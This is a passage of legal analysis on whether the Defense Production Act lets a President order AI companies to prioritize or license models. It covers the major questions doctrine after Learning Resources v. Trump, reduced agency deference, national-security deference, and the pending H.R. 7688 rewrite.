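Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must clearly authorize powers of vast significance. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, but has never said exactly which questions are major. It called the significance of a student loan program costing between $469 billion and $519 billion "staggering", and noted that the cost was ten times the amount that had triggered the doctrine in an earlier case. Ward infers that about $50 billion might be enough to make a question major, but warns that a dollar threshold is a great oversimplification.

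The doctrine's latest major test was the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from every trading partner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President "regulate" imports in an emergency. On 20 February the Court ruled 6–3 that the statute does not authorize tariffs. The justices fell into three camps, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains:

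| Justices | Were the tariffs lawful? | Role of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applies, even to emergencies and to tariffs that affect foreign affairs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Does not apply in foreign affairs |

Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources*, so a company can't assume it would win a case about AI just by calling the question "major". *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) argues that the decision may affect delegated powers well beyond trade, but that the doctrine's future is far from settled.

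The reasoning that all six majority justices shared may be a bigger problem for the license order. They observed that the emergency statute lists many powers, but not the power to impose tariffs. When Congress lets a President set tariffs, it says so clearly and adds limits. No earlier President had found a tariff power in the statute.

Much the same is true of licenses under section 101. That section refers to priority, acceptance, performance and allocation, but never to permission to develop a product. No President has used it to require such permission since Congress passed the Act in 1950. Section 721 of the same Act, by contrast, explicitly lets the President "suspend or prohibit" certain foreign takeovers of American companies. A judge could reasonably ask why Congress wrote that power into section 721 if section 101 already allowed prohibitions of that kind.

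The government's best reply also comes from the tariff case. The Court distinguished an older trade law, which it had once read broadly, because that law has "sweeping, discretion-conferring language" that the emergency statute lacks. Section 101(a)(2) has such language too. But its words about manner, conditions and extent describe how the President may allocate, so they don't turn every restriction into an allocation.

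The license order would also look major by most measures. Mehra's revenue figure is weak evidence of scarcity, but it does show how large an industry the order would control. Mehra also counts 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024 and more than 120 in Congress. Legislators were still arguing about whether and how to regulate AI, which makes it less likely that Congress had already settled the question in 1950, 2003 or 2009.

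The grid order hardly raises the issue, because its cost is small and the Act's text directly authorizes priority. Rozenshtein notes that the Act is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress plainly intended some compulsion. He adds that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products.

Ward is more worried, and imagines a crisis in 2027 in which the President orders the big weapons makers to build new systems before older ones, and they use the major questions doctrine to fight the order in court. The companies would probably lose eventually, because the statute provides for exactly this kind of priority. But Ward is right that they could cause serious delay, and an AI company could similarly delay a government trying to stop an attack.

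### Less deference to agencies

Until 2024, courts normally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute it was in charge of. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide the best reading for themselves. Jacobi argued that the government should therefore get "no deference for its novel interpretation" in the Sable case.

In a case about AI, the judge would decide whether a model can be critical infrastructure and whether its weights are a "material", without being bound by the views of Commerce or Homeland Security. Ward points out that even Commerce's long-standing rules on rated orders are now open to challenge. The change is a much greater threat to the license order, though, because officials would have no past practice to cite for requiring a license to train a model. They have prioritized rated orders since the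 Korean War, and a judge may still find such an old and consistent practice persuasive.

### More deference on national security

Courts remain reluctant to second-guess a President about threats to the country. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry by citizens of several countries and gave great weight to his judgment on national security. Mehra thinks an AI order aimed at foreign adversaries might get similar deference.

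The comparison is imperfect because Trump was controlling who could enter the country, under an immigration law that expressly let him suspend entry. Either of the hypothetical AI orders would tell American companies what to do at home. The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine in the tariff case also refused to make an exception for foreign affairs, because the Constitution gives the power over tariffs to Congress. Congress is normally responsible for regulating domestic industry as well.

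*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that courts should stop deferring when Presidents use security arguments to reshape the domestic economy. Courts usually defer because the executive has expertise, can act quickly and can keep secrets. According to the note, those reasons are weak when the aim is to change an industry over many years, and weaker still when a President ignores his own security experts. Its examples include Biden's use of section 721 to block a Japanese company from buying U.S. Steel, reportedly against the advice of his national security adviser and his Secretaries of State and Defense.

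By that standard, the grid order deserves considerable deference. The government may have secret intelligence about the attackers and only days to respond, and its security agencies know more than a judge about which systems are in danger. A permanent licensing system would need much less speed or secrecy.

The government could fairly answer that courts have more reason to defer to it on AI than on steel, since its evidence about a model's dangerous abilities may come from classified tests. That argument might persuade some judges. The two courts in the Anthropic dispute differed on how far to trust the Pentagon's stated reasons.

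### How either order could change

The grid order is legally safe only while it stays close to an ordinary rated order. Without a contract, it would run into the problem that Gee found in Sable's case. If the operators could already get the model without waiting, the developer could question the need for the rating. And if the government reserved nearly all of a large developer's capacity for years, a judge might see the order as control of the market, which would trigger the scarcity test and perhaps the major questions doctrine.

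The license order would be easier to defend if it were much narrower. Suppose tests showed that one new model could take control of equipment used across the grid, and the President ordered its developer to delay the public release for 30 days while operators fixed the flaw. This order would address a specific threat with a direct connection to infrastructure, and it would impose a limited burden. It would meet most of Mehra's test, and a court would probably accept its purpose as national defense.

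The government would still need authority to hold a product back. It could cite Commerce's rule that an allocation order may require someone to "refrain from taking certain actions", but a regulation can't add to what the statute allows. The developer would answer that withholding a model from everyone is not allocation.

A judge could rule against either the 30-day order or the full license system by holding that "allocate" does not cover it. That would be easier than ruling that the order's purpose falls outside "national defense", because the definition is broad and judges don't like to contradict a President about what the country's defense requires. The judge could assume that the purpose qualifies, so an AI company could win without any ruling on whether AI is within "national defense".

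## How would Congress's pending rewrite change the answer?

The pending rewrite would barely change whether AI falls within "national defense". The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would add public health emergencies to the definition and leave the wording on military production, homeland security and critical infrastructure as it is. It would change the Act's powers more, mainly by limiting when and for how long the government can control a civilian market. It would also create a subcommittee to study AI, among other technologies. As of 9 December 2026, the bill was not law, and the existing Act was due to expire two days later.

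### The expiry date

Congress last gave the Act a long renewal in 2018, as part of that year's defense authorization bill, according to Nicastro. That renewal expired on 30 September 2025, and most of the Act lapsed until 12 November, when President Trump ended the lapse by signing the spending law described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). The Congressional Research Service counts one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991.

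Congress then moved the Act's next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 in another stopgap spending law. Section 2004 of that law, whose text is in the Congressional Record, changes only the date and leaves the rest of the Act as it was. The Senate passed the stopgap 90–6 in August and the House cleared it 370–48 on 1 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

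The Act therefore stayed in force through the fall. On 8 October, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

The December deadline was harder to resolve. Negotiators still had no spending deal on 7 December, according to Cohen (2026) in *BGOV Budget*. Two days later, Heckman (2026) reported in *House passes stopgap spending bill to avert government shutdown* that the House had passed a new stopgap but the Senate had postponed a procedural vote on its own version.

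If the Act lapsed again, the government could not issue new rated orders under it, make new Title III investments, or send AI companies another survey under section 705. Voluntary agreements would still be possible because section 708 is one of a few provisions that do not expire, although the definition of "national defense" it depends on does. A lapse would not settle whether the Act covers AI, since Congress could restore the Act with the same definition, as it did in 2025.

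### The bill's progress

Members of a House subcommittee on national security and finance wrote H.R. 7688, and the full Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on 15 April 2026. The bill would renew the Act until 30 September 2031.

In June, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed adding the rewrite to the annual defense bill through *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026). Congress used the same route in 2018. The House passed its defense bill on 22 July. Three weeks later, the Congressional Research Service still described H.R. 7688 as a proposal, and no senator had introduced a matching bill.

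The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, none of them devoted to the Defense Production Act. One of them could still contain a provision on it, since Davidson wanted to put the rewrite in a general title and the last division is called "Other Matters".

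### Public health joins the definition

H.R. 7688 would add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the definition of national defense, along with preparedness under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services declare a public health emergency. A President facing another pandemic or infant formula shortage would have less need to argue that the problem belonged under disaster relief or critical infrastructure.

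The change would also cover some orders for AI systems. If a health agency needed a model to design vaccines during an outbreak, it could put a priority rating on the order because of the outbreak alone, without showing that terrorists were responsible or that a vital system was at risk.

The new words might also cover a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. "Preparedness" naturally includes reducing a danger before anyone falls ill, so a program to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or to test what information models can provide about pathogens, would probably qualify. But the government would still need a power to stop the developer from releasing the model, and the bill does not create one.

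### When the President could use Title I

The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as allowing the President to use Title I's priorities and allocations powers only to address a national emergency that the President has declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. On that reading, even routine military ratings would require such an emergency. Nicastro estimates that the Department of Defense places about 300,000 rated orders a year.

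Davidson's text supports a narrower reading. It adds the new condition to the scarcity test in section 101(b), which applies only when the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Section 101(b) does not cover ordinary rated orders now, and it would not under the bill. The bill also keeps a passage in section 101(d) that requires departments to write rules for "both emergency and nonemergency conditions". That passage would make little sense if the bill ended nonemergency uses.

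The narrower reading is better, but an AI company that received an unwelcome order could cite the broader one in court. Under the broader reading, the President would have to declare a national emergency before giving grid operators priority for an AI model that repairs their software, because hacking is neither a natural disaster nor a public health emergency. This requirement would be a minor obstacle, since a President can declare a national emergency alone, as Obama did over cyberattacks in 2015.

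The new limits would matter more for a scheme to oversee AI by allocating chips only to approved developers. Such a scheme would control the general distribution of a material, so it would need a declared emergency on either reading. The bill would also cap these controls at one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the President personally reported to Congress that it was essential. A licensing system that expires after about 18 months would be of little use against a danger that people expect to grow. However, like the scarcity test, the cap mentions only materials, so it might not apply to cloud computing or model access.

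### Orders to an unwilling AI company

A smaller edit could help a company in Anthropic's position. Section 101(a) now covers what the President deems "necessary or appropriate", and the bill would delete "or appropriate". The President would still decide what to deem necessary, so judges might still defer. But it is harder to call an order necessary when other suppliers are available, as Hegseth said they were in February.

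Another change could instead help the government by letting departments "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of "critical technologies", a term the bill defines separately. If AI models fit that definition, the government might try to waive the Commerce Department rule that lets a supplier refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Commerce can already override that rule, so the practical gain would be modest. The company could also argue that removing limits on how the military uses a model does not speed up its purchase.

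The bill would also require any software bought with money appropriated under the Act to be commercial off-the-shelf software, unless no such software met the requirements, cost less or was practicable to buy. This is useful evidence that the Act covers more than physical goods, since the rule would otherwise have no purpose. The rule also favors existing AI models over specially trained ones, but it would not prevent the Pentagon from demanding a retrained model. The Pentagon normally pays for AI from other funds, and it could say that no product on the market met its needs.

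The maximum fine for refusing a rated order or a demand for information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still too small to deter a frontier developer.

Section 705 would stay as broad as it is now, but the bill would bar the President from using information collected under it to obtain sensitive personal data. The bar would hardly affect officials' questions about computing power, but it could matter if they wanted records of what a chatbot's users had typed.

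### What studying AI implies

The bill would set up a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology under the Defense Production Act Committee, the group of officials that coordinates use of the Act. The subcommittee would choose which technologies to cover after considering six fields: artificial intelligence, biotechnology, cryptography and quantum computing, materials science, semiconductors, and space. It would analyze how these technologies affect activities essential to national defense and how government and industry could use them to "improve efficiencies, encourage innovation, and address supply chain gaps".

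A lawyer for the government could argue that Congress would have little reason to ask the Act's coordinating committee to study AI unless it thought the Act already covered AI. A lawyer for an AI company could answer that legislators ask for a study when they have not made up their minds. The same bill adds public health to the definition of national defense, so its drafters could have added AI as well, but they did not.

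The other items on the list weaken both arguments. Space has been in the definition since 1970, and weapons programs plainly need semiconductors, so listing a field cannot mean that it is outside the Act. Listing a field also cannot mean that everything in it is covered, since materials science includes tennis rackets as well as armor. The list fits the view that AI comes within national defense only when a listed program needs it or has to guard against it.

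The subcommittee's work would mostly concern how to use these technologies. Its study of AI's "effects" could include harmful ones, such as an AI-assisted attack on a munitions plant. But the subcommittee would have no power to test a model or delay its release, and its existence would do little to help a President who wanted to do either.

Enactment would strengthen the government's case in a different way, because Congress would have renewed the definition for five years knowing that Biden had used the Act to question AI companies and that Hegseth had threatened to use it against one. Courts sometimes treat that kind of renewal as a sign that Congress accepts how officials read a law. The argument would be fairly good for Biden's survey, which officials carried out, but poor for Hegseth's threat, which never became an order. A one-sentence extension in a stopgap funding bill is much weaker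 evidence, because few members were thinking about AI when they voted to keep the government open. If the bill fails, it will show only what one House committee was willing to approve.

### Narrow the definition, supervise it, or write a new law

Congress could also settle the matter more directly. It could cut the definition back to military needs, keep it broad and watch its use more closely, or deal with AI in a separate statute. These choices would have different effects on the five routes by which AI can come under the Act:

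| Route | Military-only definition | Broad definition with more oversight (H.R. 7688) | Separate AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in a military program | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI as critical infrastructure | Removed | Unchanged | Unchanged unless the new law says otherwise |
| AI that protects infrastructure | Only for military systems | Unchanged, with public health uses added | Unchanged unless the new law says otherwise |
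| AI as a threat to infrastructure | Mostly removed | Biological dangers added; controls on materials limited in time | The new law would probably govern |
| Data centers and their power | Only for military work | Covered as now, perhaps with faster permits | Unchanged unless the new law says otherwise |

The case for narrowing the definition is that a President should not be able to direct private companies by calling almost any problem a matter of defense. Grabow's criticism of the widening definition is in line with this argument, as is the title of the March 2024 House hearing at which Nicastro testified, which refers to "restoring national security as the focus" of the Act. Two years later, members of the same subcommittee introduced a bill that widens the definition, which suggests that narrowing has limited support even among legislators who worry about overuse.

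One drawback of a narrow definition is that the government could no longer use the Act to put banks' repair orders first if attackers disabled their data networks. Senator Bennett wanted that power in 2003. A narrow definition would also do little for a company in Anthropic's position, since the government could still use the Act for military needs. It might not stop another AI survey either, because Commerce justified the last one mainly by the needs of arms manufacturers. Much of the effect would depend on the wording. A return to the 1992 definition, for example, would still cover energy production, including most of the power supply for data centers.

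H.R. 7688 mostly takes the second approach. Departments would have to publish their uses of the Act on a dashboard, write annual strategies for using it, and testify to Congress. The bill would also end the emergency waivers that Trump used for his April energy determinations. In exchange, it would drop the requirement for an act of Congress before large Title III purchases and let up to $2 billion in unspent money carry over each year, instead of $750 million. The President could also waive rules to speed permits for infrastructure needed to produce critical technologies, which might help data centers if AI counts as a critical technology.

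More reporting would make misuse easier to notice, but it would not help a judge decide whether "allocate" includes holding a model back or whether the President can rewrite a developer's terms of sale.

Only a separate law could answer those questions directly. Congress could require safety tests before release, say who may delay a model and for how long, and set rules for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Baker and Rozenshtein both preferred legislation to stretching the Act. Such a law would be politically difficult. Congress has considered many AI bills, but Trump opposes "any form of robust regulation", and a compromise might be weaker than its supporters hoped.

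A separate law would probably narrow the Defense Production Act in practice even if it never mentioned the Act. Suppose Congress required developers to give the government 30 days to test a model but refused to let officials block its release. A President who then used the Act to block a release would be relying on general language to claim a power that Congress had just declined to give. Under Justice Jackson's reasoning in the steel seizure case, a President's position is weakest in that situation. Rated orders for AI systems that defend a power grid would not conflict with such a law, so the government could keep issuing them.
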